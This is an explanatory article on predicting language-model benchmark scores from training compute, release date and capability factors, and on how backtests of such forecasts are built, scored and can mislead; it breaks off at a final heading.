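# Predicting the benchmark scores of later language models from training compute: how the predictions fared when tested

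## What is being predicted, and from what?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually one number, the share of items the model got right. Forecasting a benchmark score means estimating that number for a model that nobody has tested yet, and often for one that nobody has built. Forecasters most often plot the scores of earlier models against the amount of computation used to train each one, fit an S-shaped curve, and read off the score at the larger amount of computation that a later model will use.

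### The score

Meta's Llama 3 models are an example of the kind of data involved. They come in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports that they scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The score rose by about 14 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but by less than 4 from 70 to 405 billion.

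The usable range of scores is also narrower than 0 to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep scores from reaching 100%.

A model also has no single true score on a benchmark. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats each result as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the prompting method, the amount of computation allowed for answering and the marking procedure. Changing the setup can change the score a lot. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, with a deliberately simple scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). The model fixed about 33% of the bugs. With the best public scaffold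 known to use the same model, it fixed 62.2%. A curve based on training compute gives the same forecast for both setups, because the model's training was the same.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate it, one from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, and the other from the hardware and how long it ran.

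Most studies of benchmark forecasting take the first route, with a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Text enters the network in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, so for D tokens:

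C ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters (N), and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (D). The formula 6ND gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Meta reports.

The rule drops some smaller terms, which hardly matters here. More importantly, it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training (the later tuning that makes the model a usable assistant) and the computation the model uses when it answers. The result also doesn't reflect how well the developer divided compute between model size and training text. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be ideal for the budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To make such models comparable, Pimpale and colleagues replace the original figure with scaled compute, which is the least compute that would have reached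 the same estimated loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) with the optimal balance of parameters and tokens.

Many of the best-known models have no training-compute estimate from which to predict their scores. Costa assembled records on 62 systems and found estimates for all 35 whose parameters anyone can download. He found none for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. He chose the systems for the purpose, so the proportions may not hold for all systems, but the estimates are missing for the kind of model that most forecasts try to predict.

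Forecasters put compute on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, because training compute varies so much between models. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) runs from a tiny version of Google's LaMDA at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴, and the largest Llama 3 model used about 120 times as much as GPT-3. On a linear axis long enough to include that Llama 3 model, GPT-3 would be less than 1% of the way from the left edge, and nearly all the smaller models would be crowded against the edge.

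A better reason for plotting compute on a logarithmic scale is that improvement seems to depend on the factor by which compute grows rather than the amount added. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the model is the best size for that compute. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, wherever in the range the increase starts. On this scale, an extrapolation of "one order of magnitude" looks like a short step, but it means ten times as much compute.

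### The curve

A straight line through the scores would soon leave the scale. If a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the line reaches 100% after two and a half such increases and then carries on to 110%. So the usual formula passes the line through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

score = σ(a + b · log₁₀ C), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

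The inverse of the sigmoid is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Applied to both sides, it turns the S-curve back into a straight line:

ln( score / (1 − score) ) = a + b · log₁₀ C

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) write the relation in this form in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, but they use the error rate instead of the score, which only reverses the signs.

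The slope b is the amount that each tenfold increase in compute adds to the logit, so each such increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by eᵇ. The number a is the logit of a model trained with a single operation, which has no useful meaning alone, but a and b together fix where the curve sits, because the score passes 50% where log₁₀ C equals −a/b. With invented values of b = 1.5 and a = −36, the midpoint falls at 10²⁴ FLOP. The score is 18% at 10²³, 50% at 10²⁴, 82% at 10²⁵ and 95% at 10²⁶. The odds grow by the same factor of about 4.5 at every step, but the last step adds less than half as many percentage points as the one before it.

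Two arguments support an S-shaped curve. Lukas Finnveden, in the 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, reasoned that a model starts at the level of guessing, improves quickly as it assembles rules of thumb, and then slowly approaches the limit the test allows. Ho and colleagues argue that a test distinguishes between models while its items are neither too hard nor too easy for them, with presumably gradual transitions into and out of that range. Neither argument favors the particular sigmoid used here, which is symmetrical about its midpoint and used largely because it is simple. Finnveden also fitted straight lines, and guessed that his sigmoids were more likely to be too low than too high because the data still looked fairly straight.

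Scores on multiple-choice tests need adjusting because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Finnveden subtracted the chance score and divided by the difference between the maximum score and chance, so 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. Others estimate the curve's floor and ceiling from the data, which is more flexible but adds two parameters to estimate from the same few models.

### Compute, release date and capability factors

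Compute is the natural predictor if you think of a model as the product of its training budget, but developers get different results from the same budget. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models trained with the same recipe, general capability rises almost linearly with log compute, but the line differs from family to family. A single curve fitted to all the families averages over those differences.

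Release date is a cruder predictor than training compute, but it is easier to obtain. Pimpale and colleagues concede that there is no inherent reason for a date to influence performance. They use it as a proxy for both the growth of training compute and the improvement of methods. They cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubled about every nine months, or grew about tenfold in two and a half years. Because models get bigger over time, the effects of date and compute are hard to separate. *One Capability or Many* (2026), a statistical study of what benchmarks have in common, found that correcting the scores for both compute and date removed no more of their shared variation than correcting for date alone. The paper's likely explanation is that later models are also larger.

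A capability factor summarizes a model's scores on many benchmarks in one number. The most common one, PC-1, is the first principal component of a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In effect, it is a weighted average of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Ruan and colleagues found that PC-1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variation among the models they studied. Ho and colleagues estimate a similar number by assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and modeling the score as a sigmoid function of the difference between the two. Another summary is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

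These inputs become available at different times, which matters a great deal for forecasting. A developer can set the compute of a training run before it starts, and anyone can pick a future date. A capability factor comes from testing the finished model or, with Elo, from having voters judge it. Forecasters can therefore use the factor to predict an existing model's score on a benchmark it has not yet been tested on, but for a model that does not exist yet, they must predict the factor first. Pimpale and colleagues predict such a model's score in two steps, using a straight line to get from date or compute to the factor and a sigmoid to get from the factor to the score.

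### Why a close fit proves little

Fitting a curve means choosing a and b so that the curve passes as near as possible to the known scores. Statisticians call its closeness to those scores in-sample fit, and we should expect it to be good because a and b were chosen to make it so. A forecast concerns out-of-sample models, whose scores were not used to choose a and b. Curves that agree on in-sample models can disagree widely on out-of-sample ones. In the invented example below, one column shows the curve from above, which has a ceiling of 100%. The other shows a curve with a ceiling of 50%, an exaggerated case, which equals half of σ(−37.83 + 1.62 · log₁₀ C).

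| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, ceiling of 100% | Score, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10²² | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 10²³ | 18.2% | 18.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 81.8% | 46.8% |

Someone with models only up to 10²³ FLOP could not tell the two curves apart, because real scores scatter by far more than the third of a point that separates them. At 10²⁵ FLOP the curves are 35 points apart. Finnveden had this problem with GPT-3, because it is hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend. Ho and colleagues have the same problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which almost every model so far is on the flat early part of the curve.

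Later models can also differ from earlier ones in ways that a curve fitted to the earlier ones cannot capture. If developers find a better training method, the same compute produces a higher score, and a and b change. Results from Pimpale and colleagues show how little a good fit guarantees. Compute and date each tracked both PC-1 and Elo closely, with R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.91 in all four pairings. But when the researchers used those four routes to predict the benchmark scores of later models, the worst route's typical error was more than double that of the best.

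### Who wants the forecasts

Developers want to predict how well a model will perform before they pay to train it. Meta made such a forecast for the largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on correct answers. They then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy, adding older Llama 2 models in this second step. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. This is encouraging, but the conditions favored an accurate forecast. Meta chose how its own small models were trained, and the finished model scored 96.9% after post-training, so a forecast could not have been much too high.

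Others, such as Pimpale and colleagues, want to predict when models acting as autonomous agents will reach critical levels of skill in areas such as cybersecurity and AI research, so that society can prepare. They care more about the best model of its time than the average one, and they usually don't know how much compute was used to train it, so they may have only a release date to predict from.

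This line of work began with Finnveden's 2020 post, which extrapolated the results of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes. Finnveden (2023), a collection also titled *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, combines that post with two follow-ups that checked the projections against newer models. Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores in August 2021 and reviewed the first results a year later. In 2024, David Owen fitted compute curves to public models from many different families, and Ruan and colleagues proposed capability factors as a better measure. In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared compute, date, PC-1 and Elo on 38 models. The latest large test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), returns to the sigmoid in log compute and measures how well a curve fitted to one generation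 of models describes the best scores of the next.

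## How is such a test built, and how can it mislead?

To backtest a forecasting method, researchers fit a curve to the models on one side of a cutoff, use it to predict the scores of the models on the other side, and compare the predictions with the real scores. They do not have to wait for new models, because the later ones already exist. But this also means that they can know the results while they are still designing the test, which can make a backtest misleading in several ways.

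### Building the test

Researchers first choose models and benchmarks. Scores depend on the testing setup, so they prefer results from a source that runs every model in the same way. Pimpale and colleagues used six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and kept only the 38 models that also had an Elo rating. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. For most of their tests they used only pretrained models, because instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) would have complicated the comparison.

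Next, the researchers set the cutoff and fit the curve to the models that fall before it. They also have to choose the curve's floor and ceiling, which differ between studies. Pimpale and colleagues used a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, except on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1, where they set the ceiling at 1.67. Ruan and colleagues allowed a floor of up to 0.2, although most of their fits ended up without one. Zhang and colleagues estimated both limits from the data.

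Researchers then put each later model's compute, release date or capability factor into the fitted curve to get a predicted score, and measure how far that is from the actual score.

### Where to put the cutoff

A cutoff by release date puts researchers in the position of someone forecasting on that day. Later models may use more compute, better data and better training methods, so the test shows how well the curve predicts scores when all of these may change together. But a later model is not always larger. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, which run to March 2025, 167 models from the earliest of four periods were versions of Llama 3 8B, and so were 197 models from the last period. The later ones were new post-trained versions of the same old pretrained model, so their pretraining compute was the same.

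A compute cutoff tests whether the scores of models trained with less compute can predict those of models trained with more. Ruan and colleagues usually set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 models to fit and 30 to predict. This split ignores release dates. Gemma 2B, from 2024, falls below the cutoff, and BLOOM, a much larger model from 2022, falls above it, so the test uses a 2024 model to help predict a 2022 one. That is reasonable for studying scale, but a forecaster working before BLOOM's release would not have had Gemma 2B's scores.

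A test within one model family separates the effect of compute from the effect of changes in method more cleanly. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia family, whose eight sizes range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included versions saved partway through training. They always predicted the score of the model trained with the most compute, about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, but refitted the curve repeatedly, each time raising the compute limit for the models included in the fit. This shows how the prediction error varies with the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target, while the training recipe stays nearly constant.

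When a developer keeps a model's compute secret, researchers can still divide models by performance. Ruan and colleagues did this for two benchmarks of AI agents, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of scorers, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and tested whether a curve fitted to the weaker models could predict the held-out scores. This split introduces a bias because it selects the test models by the same scores that the curve has to predict. Some models reach the top group partly by luck, so the curve will tend to be too low for them. This bias makes the test harder for the method. Holding out only the top 10% also leaves very few models to predict.

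### Expanding windows

Results from a single cutoff may depend on what happened just after it. The tutorial *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends moving the cutoff forward and repeating the test.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted their models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted the curve to group 1 to predict group 2, then to groups 1 and 2 to predict group 3, and finally to groups 1 to 3 to predict group 4. This is an expanding window, because the set of fitted models grows each time. Zhang and colleagues instead dropped old models as new ones came in. They fitted each period separately and tested the curve only on the next period.

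Expanding windows suit small datasets because each fit uses all the earlier data. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combining forecasts, most practitioners prefer them, especially when the data series is short. But old models stay in the fit after developers have changed their training methods, and they pull the curve down toward scores that a newer model would beat with the same compute. The three tests are also not fully independent, because every fit includes group 1.

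### A worked example

Suppose that two models exist. One used 10²² FLOP and scored 0.30, and the other used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 0.60. We want to predict the score of a later model that uses 10²⁵ FLOP. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A plain sigmoid has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The logits of the two scores are −0.847 and 0.405, which are 1.253 apart. The models are two orders of magnitude apart in compute, so the slope is 0.626 per order of magnitude. One more order of magnitude gives:

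logit at 10²⁵ FLOP = 0.405 + 0.626 ≈ 1.03, so the predicted score is σ(1.03) ≈ 0.74

Now suppose that the benchmark consists of four-option questions, so that guessing earns 0.25. With Finnveden's adjustment for guessing, the scores become (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.067 and (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.467, with logits of −2.64 and −0.13. The slope is now 1.25 per order of magnitude, twice as steep as before, because a score of 0.30 is barely better than guessing and the larger model has therefore improved much more. At 10²⁵ FLOP the logit is about 1.12, the rescaled score is 0.754, and the predicted score is:

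0.25 + 0.75 × 0.754 ≈ 0.82

If the later model scores 0.80, the plain sigmoid's prediction was 6 points too low and that of the curve with the guessing floor was 2 points too high. The curve's ceiling also affects the prediction, since even a perfect model might score only 0.90 if, for example, 10% of the answer key is wrong.

| Assumed floor | Assumed ceiling | Prediction at 10²⁵ FLOP | Error if the real score is 0.80 |
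|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 6 points too low |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 points too high |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 8 points too low |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2 points too low |

All four curves pass exactly through both known scores, so we can't choose between them by fit, yet their predictions are up to 10 points apart. Here the floor matters more than the ceiling because the smaller model scored so close to 0.25. The result also doesn't prove that the curves with a guessing floor are better. If the later model had scored 0.75, the plain sigmoid would have been within about a point, and the curve with a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1 would have been about 7 points too high. The floor is justified because the questions have four options, which we knew before we saw the score.

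### Measuring the error

The absolute error is the distance between the predicted and the real score, usually in percentage points. With several later models, researchers need an average. Take four invented errors of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points. The mean absolute error is 4 points. For the mean squared error (MSE), we square each error before averaging. With scores written as fractions, this gives:

MSE = (0.02² + 0.02² + 0.02² + 0.10²) / 4 = 0.0028

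The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so the MSE of 0.0028 here gives an RMSE of 0.053, or 5.3 points. The RMSE is larger than the mean absolute error because squaring gives the one large error more weight. Ruan and colleagues report MSE and Pimpale and colleagues report RMSE, so readers need to take the square root of the MSE before comparing the two papers. Otherwise, the errors reported as MSE will look much smaller than they are.

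These measures also don't show the direction of the errors. A method that is always 5 points too low has the same RMSE as one that is sometimes 5 points too high and sometimes 5 points too low, although a constant error is much easier to correct.

Some studies use other scales. Schaeffer and colleagues predict the negative logarithm of the pass rate (the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds) and report the error as a proportion of that logarithm. If the real pass rate is 10%, a 10% error on this scale means a prediction of about 8% or 13%, not 0% or 20%. Zhang and colleagues fit an upper boundary instead of an average, and check whether the intended share of later models score at or below it.

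### Comparing with a simple baseline

An error of 6 points could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the score was to predict. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing every method with a very simple one. The simplest is the "no change" forecast, which repeats the last known value. For benchmark scores, that could mean predicting that the next frontier model will score the same as the best earlier one.

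In the worked example, the no-change forecast is 0.60. If the later model scores 0.80, that forecast is 20 points too low, and the plain sigmoid's 6-point error is a big improvement. If the later model scores only 0.65, the no-change forecast is off by 5 points and the plain sigmoid by 9, so the sigmoid is less accurate than assuming no change.

A forecast of no change is easy to beat over several years, because the best scores tend to rise, but it can be hard to beat over a few months. Some of Pimpale and colleagues' test periods lasted only two months. Their comparison of six methods can show which is best, but not whether the best one beats a no-change forecast.

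The best score among earlier models is the wrong baseline for a mixed group of later models that includes many small ones, because it would be too high for most of them. A single typical value for the whole group is fairer. Zhang and colleagues include such a baseline, a boundary that stays the same at every level of compute, so they can measure how much knowing a model's compute improves the prediction.

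### How a test can make a method look too good

The most direct problem is data leakage, where information from after the cutoff gets into the fit. Capability factors are especially prone to it. If the table used to compute PC-1 includes later models, PC-1's weights already reflect how those models differ from earlier ones, even if the researchers fit the final curve only to earlier models. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same mistake in ordinary forecasting, where people often normalize or smooth a whole data series before splitting it.

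Ruan and colleagues avoided this by calculating the weights, and the estimates they used to fill in missing scores, from only the models used for fitting. Pimpale and colleagues also used only the data available at each cutoff, and they left the target benchmark out of PC-1 so that they weren't predicting a score partly from itself. Later data is harder to keep out of Elo ratings, because a model's rating depends on the models it is compared with. A rating taken from today's leaderboard can therefore reflect votes on models released after the cutoff.

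Researchers can also let later results influence their choices without including later data in the fit. If they try several curves and report the one that best predicted the later models, its error will look smaller than it should, because they used those models to choose it. Zhang and colleagues adopted the sigmoid partly because it did well on later periods. The choice can't have mattered much here, because a more flexible curve had almost the same average loss on those periods (0.00492, against 0.00493 for the sigmoid).

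The choice of benchmarks raises the same concern. When Ruan and colleagues extended their tests to the newer leaderboard, they kept three of its six benchmarks. They dropped IFEval and MUSR because existing open models scored too poorly on them, and MMLU-Pro because predicting it from their other benchmarks would have been too easy. The reasons are sensible, but a forecaster would not have known which benchmarks would soon show useful progress. The results therefore apply only to benchmarks on which progress has already started.

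The choice of cutoff can also have a large effect on the results. Ruan and colleagues therefore compared the methods across a range of cutoffs, with test sets ranging from 60% of the models down to 5%. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to check them against new models four months later. This is the stronger safeguard, because nobody can fit a curve to models that don't exist yet.

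A test on later models may also not extrapolate in compute. Zhang and colleagues deliberately score only later models whose compute lies within the range of the earlier ones. This is the right way to test whether the relation between compute and scores changes over time, but low errors in such a test are not evidence that the curve holds at ten times the compute.

Tests on frontier models can mislead because there are so few of these models. Pimpale and colleagues scored their complete methods only on frontier models, skipped any test group that had none, and warn that the resulting errors are noisy. A single unusual model can also change which models count as frontier. Zhang and colleagues describe a model built on Llama 3.2 1B that scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, when the next-best model with the same base scored 0.36. They did not establish why, but the model's name includes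 "Benchmaxx", and they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible causes of such spikes. By the usual definition, this model would be on the frontier, and every larger model with a score below 0.83 would not.

Finally, a benchmark near its ceiling is too easy to predict. If the earlier models score 0.96 and the later ones 0.98, almost any curve will predict the later scores to within a few points, and so will a forecast of no change. Ruan and colleagues found that too many of their fitted models were already nearly perfect on arithmetic tasks, so they lowered the cutoff for those tasks to a quarter of its usual value.

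Near the floor, the errors also look small while every model is guessing, but the fitted curve is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the smaller model in the worked example had scored 0.28 instead of 0.30, a difference of two questions in a hundred, the prediction for 10²⁵ FLOP would rise from 0.82 to 0.85 with the guessing floor. With the plain sigmoid, it would rise by only about 0.01.

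### Conditional predictions and forecasts

A conditional prediction takes the later model's compute or capability factor as known, while a forecast also requires predicting that input from information available at the cutoff.

Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its own scores on simpler benchmarks. The prediction is conditional on having those scores, so it can help someone decide whether an expensive agent test is worth running, but it doesn't indicate when a model that good would arrive. The curves they published in advance are conditional in the same way when they rely on capability factors.

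A forecast, which relies on an estimate of compute, can have a very different error from a conditional prediction, which uses the actual compute. For example, a forecaster using the plain sigmoid might expect the next model to use 10²⁵ FLOP and predict a score of 0.74. If the developer actually uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model scores 0.80, the forecast is 6 points too low, but the conditional prediction is 0.79, which is only 1 point too low. Errors in the compute estimate and the curve can also cancel out. If the developer uses only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model still scores 0.74, the forecast is exactly right, but the conditional prediction is 0.67, which is 7 points too low.

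Pimpale and colleagues run two backtests. One tests only the final step, giving the sigmoid each later model's own PC-1 or Elo. The other tests the whole route from compute or release date to benchmark score. The errors in the first backtest don't show how well the scores could have been forecast before the models existed.

A developer chooses how much compute to train a model with, so it can make a real forecast from that figure, but an outsider usually has to guess it. Backtests based on compute nevertheless use the later model's actual compute, or the best estimate made after its release. A backtest that compares compute with release date therefore favors compute, because it uses information that most forecasters would not have had.

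## How far ahead in compute do the fits stay accurate?

David Owen tested his 2024 compute curves for public models on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Later papers report that he could predict aggregate scores fairly well but individual tasks much less well. So a fit's accuracy depends on the kind of score as well as on the gap in compute. Researchers have measured the effect of the gap most directly among models trained with the same recipe, which differ in little besides compute.

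### Moving the compute limit

The most direct test is the Pythia backtest by Schaeffer and colleagues, who kept predicting the same model while raising the compute limit for the models in the fit. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The model writes out its own answers, and pass@k is its pass rate with k attempts at each problem. Their curve follows a form that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

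−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

C is the training compute. E₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute would remove, while C₀ and α set the size of the removable part and how fast it shrinks. E₀, C₀ and α all depend on k. With one attempt per GSM8K problem, α is about 0.12, so ten times the compute removes about 24% of the removable part. With 10,000 attempts, α is about 0.38, and the same increase removes about 58%.

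The target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model after 300 billion tokens. On GSM8K, the error fell as the researchers raised the compute limit for the checkpoints (saved versions of a model) used in the fit, and then leveled off. With one or 100 attempts per problem, it leveled off at about 10% once the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute (at least a hundredth of it). With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Fits that used only checkpoints with less compute had larger errors and gave unreliable values for E₀, C₀ and α.

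These errors are proportions of −log(pass@k), not percentage points. With 10,000 attempts, the model solves nearly every GSM8K problem at least once, so −log(pass@k) is close to zero and a small miss produces a large proportional error. If the forecast is 96% and the actual rate is 98%, the error is about 100%.

Even the full set of checkpoints does not determine the curve's ceiling. For one attempt on GSM8K, the fit gives an E₀ of about 2, which implies a ceiling of about 14% if the logarithm is natural. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a version with parameters and tokens as separate inputs. It followed the checkpoints more closely, but its E₀ of 3.87 implies a ceiling of about 2%. The two versions predicted the target about equally well, so accuracy over two orders of magnitude gives little reason to prefer either ceiling.

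A third version replaced compute with the probability that the model assigns to a correct worked solution. Its fitted parameters were stable even when the fit used only checkpoints trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The researchers consider this promising for long-range forecasts, but overall the predictions were no more accurate than those of the other versions. A forecaster would also have to predict that probability for a model that does not exist yet.

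The figure of two orders of magnitude comes from one model family and one target model, which used less than a thousandth as much compute as the largest Llama 3 model. The figure also varies between benchmarks. On MATH, the compute exponent α was stable over about three orders of magnitude, and the researchers don't know why.

### Predicting a larger model from a ladder of small ones

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, report errors in percentage points. They trained 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. From these they predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

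Like Meta's forecast for Llama 3, the method has two steps. The first predicts the task loss L (the loss on the right answer) from the parameters N and the tokens D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The second step turns that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid whose floor, height, slope and midpoint are all fitted:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here k is the slope of the sigmoid, which is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. The largest ladder model used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 7B target used about 80 times as much compute and the 13B target about 200 times as much, or 1.9 and 2.3 orders of magnitude more. The table shows how accurate the complete forecasts were.

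| Task | 7B predicted | 7B actual | 7B error (points) | 13B error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | +1.2 | +2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | −10.4 | −11.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | +3.1 | +3.5 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | −5.2 | −3.7 |

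The mean absolute error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The error depended far more on the task than on the extra compute. On four tasks the forecasts were within about 2 points for both models, while on ARC-Challenge they were more than 10 points too low for both. On ARC-Challenge, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy at a given loss, so both errors lowered the forecasts.

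These results are for tasks that already looked predictable. Bhagia and colleagues left out two of the ten tasks in their source suite, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily among the small models. This choice is fair because it uses only the small models, but it means the average error doesn't cover every task someone might want to forecast.

They also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. For ten tasks (the eight above and the two they had dropped), they measured how much the loss varied across the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Tasks whose loss varied more tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target. But much of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the most variable loss and by far the largest error. The published figures for the other nine tasks give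 a correlation of only about 0.3.

To test how far ahead the fits stay accurate, the researchers removed the ladder models that used the most compute and predicted the 7B target again. With the full ladder, which used 3.2% of the target's compute, the MMLU forecast was off by 1.3% of the real score. With a ladder that used 0.1%, it was off by about 12%, or roughly 6 points. The target then used more than 1,000 times the compute of the largest remaining model. Distance may not be the only cause of the larger error, because the shorter ladder also had only about six models left to estimate the five numbers in the first step. On the two ARC tasks, the errors got slightly smaller with less compute, which the researchers attributed to noise.

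Predictions from compute alone were usually less accurate than predictions from parameters and tokens. When Bhagia and colleagues used only compute in the first step, the error in the predicted MMLU loss for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 4.3%. Compute doesn't reflect the balance between model size and amount of training text, and the targets had far more text per parameter than any ladder model. The ARC tasks were again exceptions, because compute alone gave smaller errors on them.

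### Predicting the rest of a training run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a fixed curve to forecast benchmark scores. They trained it on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, together with the probabilities that the run's model gives to the individual tokens of a test text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

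On 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that relate accuracy to average loss. The logistic curves had one advantage, because the researchers gave them the true loss at the later point in training, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

The step in compute is short, though, since a complete run uses only five times as much compute as its first 20%, a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Scores on some tasks also hardly changed. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, barely worse than the logistic curve's 3.6, while the network's error was 2.0. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description, the errors were 6.6 points for the average, 4.0 for the logistic curve and 0.5 for the network.

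A version of the network given only the run's earlier scores, and no information about loss, achieved about 90% of the full network's improvement over the logistic curves. Knowing a model's scores so far therefore helps a great deal in predicting its later ones, but an outsider predicting another company's next model doesn't have those scores.

### Why predicting across developers is harder

In these tests the researchers knew the compute exactly and evaluated every model the same way. In the ladder and Pythia tests, the small models also shared the target's architecture and training data. None of this holds for a typical collection of public models. Ruan and colleagues found that each family of models has its own relation between compute and capability. *Sloth* (2024), which introduces a way to fit scaling laws to several families at once, attributes these differences to training setup and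 data processing, and concludes that a single law typically fails to predict all models accurately.

The effect can be large even when the curves have the same shape. Suppose the invented sigmoid from earlier, with a slope of 1.5 and a score of 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, fits one developer's models perfectly. A second developer needs only a third as much compute to reach the same score, a difference of about half an order of magnitude. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the second developer's model scores about 68%, so the first developer's curve predicts a score about 18 points too low, even without any extrapolation in compute.

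Hu and colleagues fitted the logistic curves to one set of models, then tested them on the Pythia family and on OLMo-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of a familiar recipe that differed only in their random starting point. Some of the test models were also much larger than any in the fit, so the change of recipe may not explain the whole increase.

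### Many tasks do not follow a simple curve

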